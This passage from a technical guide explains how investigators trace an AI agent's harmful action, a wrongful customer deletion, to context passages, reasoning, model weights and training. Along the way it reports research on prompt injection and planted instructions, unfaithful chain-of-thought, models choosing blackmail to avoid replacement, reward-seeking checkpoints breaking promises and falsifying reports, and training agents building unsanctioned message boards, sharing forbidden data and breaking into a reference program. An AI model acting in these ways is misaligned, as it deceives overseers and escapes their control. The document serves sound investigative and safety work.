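5. Compare how often the action occurs.

### Finding the decisive step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. If a run has several, they choose the earliest. In the customer example, this could be the script that wrote the list of customer numbers, since a correct list would have made the later script harmless.

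Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use replay to find the first change after which the correct result can no longer be reached. By that test, the deletion is the decisive step, because the agent could still have discarded the list a second earlier. The first definition is more useful for finding a cause, and this one for deciding where a safeguard had to act.

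Some failures have no decisive step of the second kind. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failed runs of customer-service agents and could verify such a step in only 66 (11.1 percent). In most of the others, the agent gave up although none of its actions had made the goal unreachable. Failures like these are harder to trace to a particular step than a wrongful deletion is.

Reading transcripts to find the step that caused a failure is slow. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems for a benchmark called Who&When. The experts spent about 84 hours on this and were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

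The researchers then gave the same task to language models. The best method for naming the responsible agent showed the model the whole log at once and was right 53.5 percent of the time. The best method for naming the exact step went through the log one step at a time and was right 14.2 percent of the time. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at naming the step was close to zero.

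Later methods do better. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model doing the analysis is not given the task's correct result.

| Method | Hand-built system: agent | Hand-built system: step | Automatically built systems: agent | Automatically built systems: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log at once (2025) | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
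| One step at a time (2025) | 32.8 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| CHIEF (2026) | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

The last row comes from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). Its method, EMFA, maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, follows errors along those links, and selects up to four candidates. A model then judges whether correcting each candidate would have saved the run, but EMFA never reruns the task to test that judgment. Naagarajan and Streif list a slightly higher published result, 51.6 percent, for steps in the automatically built systems.

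Even the best methods therefore identify the wrong step about half the time or more. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found many cases in the hand-built system where the predicted step was more than 30 steps from the true one.

High scores on other benchmarks can be misleading because a method can reach them with shortcuts that wouldn't help with the customer deletion. In three groups of runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time, because the labels usually marked the point where the agent gave up. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found another shortcut in one subset of Who&When Pro, a benchmark made by planting errors in runs. In that subset, planting the error left no reasoning after it, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7 percent of the time.

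Automated methods are more reliable for spotting patterns than for settling a single case. All three of the original Who&When methods correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system caused the most failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the automated proposal separate from the attribution that a person signs. It also warns that the fault may lie outside the agent, for instance in a check that crashed or timed out. For the customer run, the investigator could use an automated ranking to choose restart points and then test them by resampling.

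### Choosing and changing the passages

The context at the decisive step contains the standing instructions, tool descriptions, retrieved documents, memories, script output and the agent's own earlier text. Investigators can start with passages that mention deletion, inactivity or duplicates. They should also consider text that is missing. If compaction dropped the instruction "merge, never delete", they can put it back and see whether the deletion rate falls.

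To measure the whole effect of a line in a document, the investigator should restart the run from the call that first received the document. By the time the agent writes the script that caused the incident, it may already have planned to remove stale accounts and saved a file called stale.txt. If the investigator deletes the line but leaves the plan and the filename in the context, the line can still influence the model through them.

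Removing a passage shortens the context and can leave other sentences referring to something that is no longer there. A rewrite of similar length avoids this but can introduce a new meaning. Both edits are worth trying, along with a control that removes an unrelated line of about the same length. If the control lowers the deletion rate as much as removing the "stale" line does, that line's meaning is probably not the reason.

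### Testing the "stale" line

Suppose the document's line reads "Stale accounts can be cleared during the nightly clean-up." The investigator restarts the run 200 times with the original document and 200 times with the line removed. Genuine customers are deleted in 14 of the runs with the line and in one of the runs without it.

The rates are 7 percent and 0.5 percent, a difference of 6.5 percentage points. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is:

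0.065 ± 1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 200 + 0.005 × 0.995 / 200) = 0.065 ± 0.037

This gives a range of 2.8 to 10.2 percentage points. The formula is rough when one group has only one deletion, but Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives a similar range of 2.9 to 10.9. If the line had no effect, a split as uneven as 14 to 1 would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such experiments.

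The investigator can then estimate how likely it is that the line was necessary for a deletion that did happen. This quantity is the probability of necessity:

1 − 0.005 / 0.07 ≈ 0.93

Without the line, about one deletion would be expected in 200 runs. With it there were 14, so roughly 13 of the 14, or 93 percent, would not have happened without the line. Applying this figure to the actual incident requires several assumptions:

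- The two groups of runs differ only in the line. A change of model version between them would spoil the comparison.
- The line never prevents a deletion that would otherwise have happened. If it sometimes does, for instance by prompting the model to check a customer's last order, then 0.93 is a minimum and the true figure could be higher.
- The incident resembles the 14 deletions in the experiment. If some of those scripts deleted customers for an obviously different reason, the investigator should count them separately.

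The estimate is also imprecise because it depends on a single deletion in the second group. An approximate 95 percent interval runs from 0.46 to 0.99. The data are strong evidence that the line made deletion more likely, but weaker evidence for any particular probability of necessity.

If the investigator tests 20 passages that have no effect, using the usual 5 percent threshold, on average one will appear to matter by chance. The strongest candidate therefore needs a second test with new samples. The first round of tests alone would take 4,200 runs, with 200 for each passage and 200 for the original context.

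### When two passages each suffice

Removing one passage at a time can miss a real cause. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question about a television series with "April 22, 2025". The model's context contains a genuine article with that date and a planted instruction to output the same date. Removing either one barely changes the answer, because the other is enough to produce it.

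In the customer example, the agent's long-term memory might contain a note, "clear out inactive accounts", that has the same effect as the document's line. Or the agent might delete accounts only when both passages are present, if one defines "stale" and the other permits clearing stale accounts. The table shows the deletion rates in each case.

| Passages in the context | Each is enough alone | Both are needed |
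|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Document line only | 7% | 0.5% |
| Memory note only | 7% | 0.5% |
| Both | 7% | 7% |

If either passage alone is enough to produce the 7 percent rate, removing just one won't change it, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that neither contributed. If both are needed, removing either one lowers the rate by 6.5 percentage points.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this mistake by averaging a passage's effect over different combinations of the others:

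φ(s) = Σ [|R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n!] × [v(R ∪ {s}) − v(R)]

n is the number of passages, R is a set of passages that does not include s, v is the deletion rate with only those passages present, and the sum covers every possible R. With two passages, the formula gives equal weight to adding s first and adding it second. If either passage is enough alone, each has a value of half of 6.5 plus half of 0, or 3.25 percentage points. If both are needed, each has a value of half of 0 plus half of 6.5, which is also 3.25.

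The Shapley value therefore identifies both passages in either case, but it doesn't show whether correcting one of them would solve the problem. The investigator needs the four rates in the table to determine that. Twenty passages have more than a million combinations, so it makes sense to narrow the list first and then test combinations of the few that remain.

### Faster ways to search a long context

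ContextCite, the method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, saves time by not generating new responses. It removes random sets of passages and calculates how probable the recorded response would be given the rest of the context. It then fits a simple formula, called a surrogate model, to the results:

log(f(v) / (1 − f(v))) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

In this formula, vᵢ is 1 if passage i stays in the context and 0 if ContextCite removes it, and f(v) is the probability of the recorded response. The weight wᵢ is the passage's score, and b is a constant. The left side converts the probability, which lies between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value, because a sum of weights can fall outside that range.

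ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a method that sets most of them to zero. This works because a response usually depends on only a few passages, and it allows ContextCite to run fewer tests than there are passages. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored 98 sentences with 32 random removals.

Removing passages at random also helps when either of two passages is enough to cause the action, because some of the tests remove both. Putting the deletion rates from the table above into the formula gives each passage a weight of about 1.35 before LASSO reduces it slightly, whereas removing them one at a time would give each a score of zero.

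However, f(v) is the probability of the exact recorded text, not the probability of a deletion. Without the "stale" line, the model would be less likely to name a file stale.txt, but it might delete the same customers using a file called inactive.txt. ContextCite could therefore give the line a high score just for influencing the filename. The investigator can score only the DELETE statement, but the calculation then takes the earlier part of the script, including the filename, as given. Resampling avoids both problems because it counts any script that does the same harm.

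TracLLM speeds up the search by scoring groups of passages. It keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and repeats this until each group contains one passage. It can score groups using Shapley values or simpler measures.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) scores passages in the context using the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. Within a passage, it counts only the five tokens that receive the most attention. When several passages call for the same output, the attention divides between them and each looks less important, so AttnTrace scores the passages in 30 random subsets of the context, each with 40 percent of the passages, and averages the results.

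In the AttnTrace tests, planted text led Llama 3.1 8B, a small downloadable model, to give a wrong answer. Each method then picked the five passages most responsible for that answer. Precision is the share of those five that contained planted text, and recall is the share of all passages containing planted text that the method picked.

| Method | Planted instructions: precision / recall | Time | Planted false facts: precision / recall | Time |
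|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192 s | 0.27 / 0.27 | 27 s |
| Use one passage at a time, alone | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4 s | 0.77 / 0.77 | 2 s |
| ContextCite | 0.72 / 0.60 | 411 s | 0.74 / 0.74 | 170 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 404 s | 0.80 / 0.80 | 135 s |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.81 | 22 s | 0.95 / 0.95 | 8 s |

Removing one passage at a time did badly because the researchers had planted the same instruction in five places, so the remaining copies could still have the same effect. The repetition also explains why testing each passage alone did as well as TracLLM on planted instructions. Testing each passage alone took about a hundredth of the time, but it would fail if two passages were needed together. In a separate test with planted instructions, TracLLM and AttnTrace both found 98 percent of the planted passages, but TracLLM took 389 seconds and AttnTrace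 took 21.

The planted instructions explicitly told the model to give a specific output for a specific query. The tests don't show how well the methods would find a line like the one about stale accounts, which comes from an ordinary document and leads to harm only 7 percent of the time.

A company that rents its model can't see the attention weights either. AttnTrace can use Llama as a stand-in, and it found 92 percent of the planted instructions behind GPT-5's wrong answers this way. But a stand-in shows only which passages a different model attends to, so the investigator should treat those passages as candidates and test them by resampling the original model.

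In a long agent run, a passage may influence a plan, which influences a file, which influences a script. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces such chains by finding the sources of a piece of text, then the sources of those sources, and so on. Adding this procedure to ContextCite improved every measure of accuracy for all four models tested. ContextCite needed 64 passes through the conversation for each piece of text, while methods that use attention needed one.

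*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026) studies how few model calls are needed to estimate the effect of removing each passage on its own. The method would still miss two passages that could each cause the action, because removing one leaves the other in place.

### The chain of thought as testimony

The chain of thought can quickly suggest why an agent acted, but an investigator should look for other evidence that supports the explanation, because it may be incomplete or wrong. This applies even to a sentence as explicit as "The guide says stale accounts can be cleared, so I will delete them".

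In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how complete these statements are. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

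Misleading reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on ordinary test questions, for example when a model argued for the same answer to two questions that required opposite answers. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely reliable. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out in its review of such studies that a chain of thought can also be accurate but leave out an important factor.

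Asking a model which passages it used is no better. In the TracLLM tests with planted instructions, Llama's own citations had a precision of 0.22 and a recall of 0.17 on the same question set as the table above. Larger models may do better, but an attacker can also plant an instruction to cite the wrong passage.

Investigators can test whether a sentence in the chain of thought mattered by resampling from just before it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, sampled 100 continuations with each sentence of a model's reasoning and 100 without it. They measured the sentence's importance as:

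importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of final answers when sentence Sᵢ is present, and p(A′) is the distribution when the model writes a different sentence, Tᵢ, in its place. The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ excludes replacements with a similar meaning. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A change in the deletion rate from 7 percent to 0.5 percent would give a divergence of about 0.05.

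In 20 solutions to difficult mathematics problems, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that did calculations. If the same holds for agents, the investigator should look at where the model decided how to deal with the accounts before examining the details of the script.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to check whether a model's stated reason was its real one. In its fictional scenario, a model can avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. Models that chose blackmail often wrote things like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Because a model can repeat an idea after someone removes it, the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the reasoning. Statements about survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed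 the outcome (scores of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. An investigator who accepted the statements about survival as the model's real reason would have reported the wrong motive.

Macar and colleagues also compared two ways of changing the reasoning. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect on average, and the models often ignored them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the models wrote themselves during resampling had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. In the customer example, the investigator should therefore resample until the model writes something like "I should check these accounts first", rather than typing that into its reasoning by hand. The investigator can then see whether the agent still deletes the customers.

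A third experiment shows how a passage can influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. The researchers took reasoning that was influenced by a hint but never mentioned it. They copied the first part of that reasoning into a prompt with the same question and no hint, and sampled 100 answers. Across 40 questions, the more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The hint had affected many small choices in the reasoning, such as whether to stop and reconsider. The "stale" line could influence a run in the same way, which is another reason to restart from the call where the agent first read it.

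These tests need the full chain of thought, but many providers return only a summary. Even the full text may leave out some of the reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

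A chain of thought that doesn't mention the "stale" line is weak evidence that the line had no effect. A mention is more useful, especially if it includes a detail found only in that document, because it shows that the model took in the text. Resampling is still needed to test whether the text changed what the model did.

### Injection, ambiguous instruction or model error

Even a large, well-measured effect does not show what kind of failure occurred. The "stale" line could be an attack, a badly worded instruction, or a reasonable sentence that the model misread, and each of these leaves different evidence.

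| Explanation | Source and wording | Resampling | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Someone with no authority over the agent wrote text that directs it | The rate falls when the command goes, even if the facts around it stay | Actions that don't serve the user's task; hidden text; copies of the text elsewhere |
| Ambiguous instruction | A legitimate author wrote text with two reasonable readings | The rate falls when a rewrite settles the meaning | Scripts that follow one reading or the other |
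| Model error | The instructions and documents are clear | Changing passages, alone or together, makes little difference | Code that contradicts the agent's plan, or an assumption found nowhere in the context |

In the customer example, the investigator could run another 200 tests with the line changed to "Stale accounts, meaning duplicates that the agent has already merged, can be cleared during the nightly clean-up." If only two of those runs delete genuine customers, the original line's ambiguity probably caused the deletions. Changing the line to "Never delete a customer" would be a poor test, because a new prohibition could prevent deletions whatever their cause.

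The document's history is just as important. If an employee wrote the line for human colleagues before the company had an agent, it is not an injection. If the line came from a web page, or from a notes field that customers can fill in, it may be an attack even though the wording looks innocent.

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for injections by comparing what an agent did with what the user asked for. It works backward from a suspicious tool call to the point where the agent's aims departed from the task. In 94 percent of tests, it identified where the injected text had entered. A colleague's ambiguous sentence can also lead an agent away from its task, so such a departure doesn't prove that anyone attacked the agent.

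More than one explanation can apply. With the original line, the model deleted no genuine customers in 186 of 200 runs, so it usually either found the harmless reading or ignored the line. The deletion required both an ambiguous line and a run in which the model chose the harmful reading. The standing instructions may also have contributed if they didn't define a duplicate. The investigator can test this by adding a definition and measuring the deletion rate again.

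The one deletion without the "stale" line needs its own explanation. The investigator should read that script and its context to see whether another passage had the same effect. If none did, the deletion was probably a model error, and rewriting the document would not prevent another one like it.

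## Tracing an action to the model and its training

Removing the "stale" line nearly stopped the deletions in the resampling experiment, but one run without the line still deleted genuine customers. An investigator might reasonably suspect the model. That suspicion combines three claims:

- The model version named in the log wrote the script.
- That version is more likely than others to delete customers in this situation.
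- Something in its training made it so.

Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a model may be prone to wrongful deletions without having written this script.

### Which weights produced the output

The run record includes the model name the provider returned, but a provider can serve a cheaper or more compressed model under the same name, by mistake or to save money. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that did not statistically match those of the published weights.

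Someone with a model's weights can test whether it produced the recorded output by running it on the recorded context and reply together. The model processes all the tokens at once, which is much faster than generating them. Because of rounding, the results rarely match the original calculation exactly, so the test has to distinguish mismatches caused by rounding from those caused by a different model.

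*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes. During generation, the provider saves the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. The method compresses each set into 258 bytes. A checker later recomputes the values and rejects the output if more than 38 of the 128 differ substantially, or if the smaller differences are too large on average.

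| Comparison | Values that differed substantially, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different hardware or software | At most 28 |
| Same model with an instruction secretly added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

The method made no errors in these tests. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which trained a model using computers run by strangers, used the method to check those computers' work up to 100 times faster than they produced it. However, Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning and minor prompt changes to be much harder to detect. This matters if two versions of a vendor's model differ only by a little extra training.

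*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) also notes that saved activations show a model could have processed the text, but not that the model generated it. Someone could write a script by hand, run it through the correct model and save valid activations.

Their own method also checks how the software chose each token. Many servers add a random number to each token's logit and pick the token with the highest total. Anyone with the seed can recreate those random numbers and calculate how far the recorded token fell short of the winner:

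δ = maxᵢ(zᵢ + T gᵢ) − (zₜ + T gₜ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, gᵢ is its random number, T is the temperature and t is the recorded token. At the decisive point in the customer script, with T = 1, the checker might calculate:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELETE | 2.40 | 0.10 | 2.50 |
| UPDATE | 2.08 | 0.45 | 2.53 |
| SELECT | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The checker would have picked UPDATE. If the log contains DELETE instead, δ is only 0.03, which rounding could explain. If it contains SELECT, δ is 2.23, which suggests a different model, seed or setting. A single token is weak evidence, so the checker averages the scores of many tokens.

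In tests on three models, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. About 300 tokens were enough for near-perfect detection of a model compressed to 4 bits per weight (a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect separation). Detecting a compressed KV cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With one model on mixed hardware, the basic score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 at a 1 percent false alarm rate. A variant that compares activations needed two tokens to detect the 4-bit compression, but it requires the provider to save extra data during the run.

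The script that deleted the customers is probably too short to test alone. If each of the night's 40 model calls produced 1,000 tokens, the investigator would have 40,000 tokens, which is plenty, and could test them together. But the result would apply only to the whole night, and the test might miss a provider switching models for a single call.

To use the token method, the checker must hold:

- the weights, and the numerical precision the provider says it used
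- the exact context and reply
- the sampling settings, the seed and the provider's sampling code
- a set of honest outputs from trusted hardware, to show how much variation is normal.

A company that rents a closed model has the context and reply but not the weights, so the vendor or an inspector with access to them would have to run the check. At temperature zero, the checker doesn't need the seed.

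Newer methods try to reduce this dependence on the vendor. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records activations and their hashes at the boundaries between blocks of layers. A client can then recompute selected blocks inside protected hardware. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far a provider's calculation is from an ideal calculation with no rounding, because substituting a different model produces larger errors than rounding does.

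Cryptographic proofs can let a client check a model's calculation without having its weights, but they are slow to produce. Ong and colleagues estimate that one earlier method would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a faster method that proves only a sample of the layers. For three requests to TinyLlama, a much smaller model, producing the proof took 116 seconds and checking it took 2.5 seconds. The provider must not control which layers are sampled, since altering the commitment and drawing a new sample took only about 12.5 milliseconds in one test.

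Customers can also test from the outside whether a service runs the model it advertises. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that sends five prompts 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored sample from the genuine model. Across 240 pairs of models, the test clearly separated substitutes from the genuine model, even within the same family. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that asks for facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. In the main experiment, it detected all 155 substitutions without flagging any genuine model. It also found that 7 of 28 real services did not match the model they advertised.

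These tests identify the model that is answering now, which may not be the one that wrote the script. To collect dated evidence, the company in the customer example could run the 250-request test every night and save the results. Each request should start a new conversation, because *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that another model's text in a long history can mislead identity tests. A dishonest provider could still train a weaker model to imitate the expected answers, an attack that *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) studies.

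### Whether this model is unusually prone to the action

The investigator can give several models the same recorded context and count how often each one deletes genuine customers. For example, they could restart the run 200 times per model from the call that first received the document, with and without the "stale" line.

| Model | Harmful runs with the line | Harmful runs without it |
|---|---|---|
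| Recorded version | 14 of 200 (7%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Same vendor's previous version | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 0 of 200 |
| Another vendor's model | 12 of 200 (6%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |

With the line present, the recorded version deletes customers more often than its predecessor, by 5.5 percentage points (approximate 95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 9.4). It isn't clearly worse than the other vendor's model, because the interval for that difference runs from −3.8 to 5.8 points. The upgrade probably raised the risk, but switching vendors might not lower it.

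The comparison may be unfair to the recorded version, because the investigator chose this context after that version had failed in it. The other models might do worse on other nights. A fairer test would also use contexts from many ordinary nights, selected before anyone sees the results.

The recorded context can also contain plans and code that the original model version wrote earlier in the run. Another model given this context may follow those plans even if it would never have made them. Restarting the run from the beginning avoids this but takes many more model calls. It helps to report the results of both methods, because a model that rarely gets into a dangerous situation may still handle one badly.

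### Comparing checkpoints from one training run

A developer can make the same comparison between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run included no safety training. It used reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

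The researchers wanted to know whether the model was learning to please its grader rather than its users or developers. An honest model and a reward-seeking model behave the same way when the grader rewards honesty, so counting lies would not distinguish them.

They therefore trained two copies each of an early and a late checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, based on about 300 attempts per figure.

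| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

Later checkpoints might absorb documents better or have more time to recall them while reasoning. To examine this, Højmark and colleagues also taught all four checkpoints conflicting preferences about harmless matters, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader over other authorities more often, although the increase was uncertain on some evaluations. The results changed relatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader. The researchers considered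 several other explanations and found none adequate.

Another test of the method used three models, each trained to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of four evaluations it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

Comparing checkpoints can show when a tendency grew, but a model may train on thousands of tasks between two checkpoints, and any of them could have contributed. The percentages also don't describe the released o3.

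Outside investigators often cannot make even this comparison. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), external testers until recently often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Testing that checkpoint can show that a model has a tendency, but not when the tendency began.

### What in the training contributed

No method can yet trace one agent action to one training example with confidence. The most direct attempt uses influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if its developer had left out a particular example. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied this older statistical idea to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The estimated effect of leaving out example z is:

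Δf ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ denotes the model's weights, and n is the number of training examples. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts an example, and f is the quantity the investigator wants to explain, such as the log-probability of the recorded script. The gradient, ∇, describes how a quantity changes as each weight changes. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradient of the average loss changes as the weights change.

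The formula, read from right to left, starts with the example's pull on the weights. It then estimates how far the weights would move without that pull, and how that move would affect the script's probability.

For example, suppose training sets a model's only weight to the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4. With a loss of ½(θ − x)², H is 1 and the gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. Since there are four examples, the formula predicts that leaving out the 10 would change the weight by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. Retraining without the 10 would give 2, the average of the other three numbers. The predicted change is in the right direction but too small, because the formula treats removing an example as a very small change.

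Language models require much rougher approximations. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues replaced H with a simplified version built from small blocks, which let them study models with up to 52 billion weights. The formula also assumes that no small change to the trained weights would reduce the loss, which is generally not true of large models.

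Researchers have tested the method most directly on small models. Koh and Liang retrained image classifiers without individual training examples, and the results agreed well with the method's predictions. Grosse and colleagues could not retrain their largest models this way, so they checked their approximations against more direct calculations on smaller ones. They studied text prediction by pretrained models, not agents that had learned to use tools.

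An agent's action is harder to trace for three reasons. As with ContextCite, the score applies to one exact script, not to every script that would delete the customers. If 10,000 training examples taught the same shortcut, leaving out any one would change almost nothing, even if together they caused the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts become its training data, so removing one early attempt could change all the later ones, and the formula does not include that effect.

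OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, compares a reply from one of the institute's OLMo models with the model's training data. It finds passages that appear word for word in both and shows the training documents that contain them. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds. The search requires access to the training data, which the institute publishes and most vendors don't.

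For the customer script, such a search might find `DELETE FROM customers` in hundreds of database tutorials. That could explain how the model was able to produce the command, but not why it deleted genuine customers' records that night. The tool's developers checked whether the documents were relevant to the reply, and they caution against treating a match as a cause.

Interpretability researchers look for causes inside the model. They commonly use a probe, a simple classifier used to look for a particular piece of information in the model's activations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training attempts, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

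A model may not use the information found in its activations. To test this in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also changed the activations, a technique called steering. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward during training. This is evidence that the representation affected what the model did, but it does not show which training examples created the representation.

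### The message board in OpenAI's training runs

When developers cannot isolate one training example, they can sometimes test a whole group of training experiences. In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving each other messages on an internal server meant for software packages. On 8 July, shortly before the Hugging Face intrusion, agents built a new message board from the names of folders on the server. OpenAI says these agents had "trained during the window in which there was an unintended message board".

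This makes it plausible that training taught the agents to use such message boards. OpenAI reviewed the agents' reasoning in one of the training runs for the main model involved in the intrusion. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI concludes that training reinforced the behaviour and probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents.

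However, the behaviour may have started somewhere other than the message board. OpenAI believes it arose because agents had learned to work together through an official collaboration tool and then applied the habit elsewhere. Training also rewarded some agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. In one case, an agent broke into the place where a reference program was stored and used a copy of the program as its answer.

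The test conditions may have contributed too. Tasks from a set that no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with no experience of a message board might also have looked for help with those tasks.

To show that the message board in training caused the later behaviour, OpenAI or an outside investigator would need to:

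1. Find every training attempt in which an agent read or wrote a message, and record whether it received a reward.
2. Compare checkpoints from before and after those attempts, using identical tasks in a sealed copy of the environment.
3. Return to a checkpoint from before the first message and train two copies from there, one with access to a message board and one without.
4. Repeat the training several times, because reinforcement learning can give different results from the same starting point.

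If agents trained with and without access to the original message board later built their own boards equally often, the original board would not explain the behaviour. If only the agents with access built them, that would be strong evidence that the original board contributed. A third group could have access to the board but receive no reward for attempts that used it, which would help show whether agents learned from seeing the messages or from the rewards. A fourth group could train without the official collaboration tool.

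These experiments would be expensive with a frontier model, and a smaller, cheaper model might never learn the behaviour. They would also need a much better sealed environment, because they are meant to recreate a tendency that contributed to a real intrusion.

The independent investigation did not settle the question. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. Redwood Research, the AI safety organization that took part, says that nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July and that the use of message boards in training was out of scope.

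### METR's proposal for investigating propensities

On 28 July 2026, a month before it published that investigation, METR proposed a way for independent researchers to investigate the tendencies behind an AI system's behaviour, which it calls propensities. Under the proposal, as summarized in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, AI companies would keep a systematic record of incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely.

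Investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the models' reasoning developed. They would also examine whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for causes in training, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. Finally, they would assess whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

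The table matches the access METR requests to the questions it could help answer.

| Access | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | How often the behaviour recurs, and whether it could be worse |
| Complete transcripts or the original environments | What the agents did and how their reasoning changed |
| Interviews with staff | Which safeguards were active and what the developer intended |
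| Automated searches of the training data | How often similar behaviour occurred in training |
| Retraining without selected data | Whether that data affected the behaviour |

METR describes the retraining experiments as helpful for especially thorough investigations. No other item on the list directly tests whether training data caused the behaviour. A search might find 5,000 training attempts with unauthorized messages, but the model might have behaved the same way without training on them.

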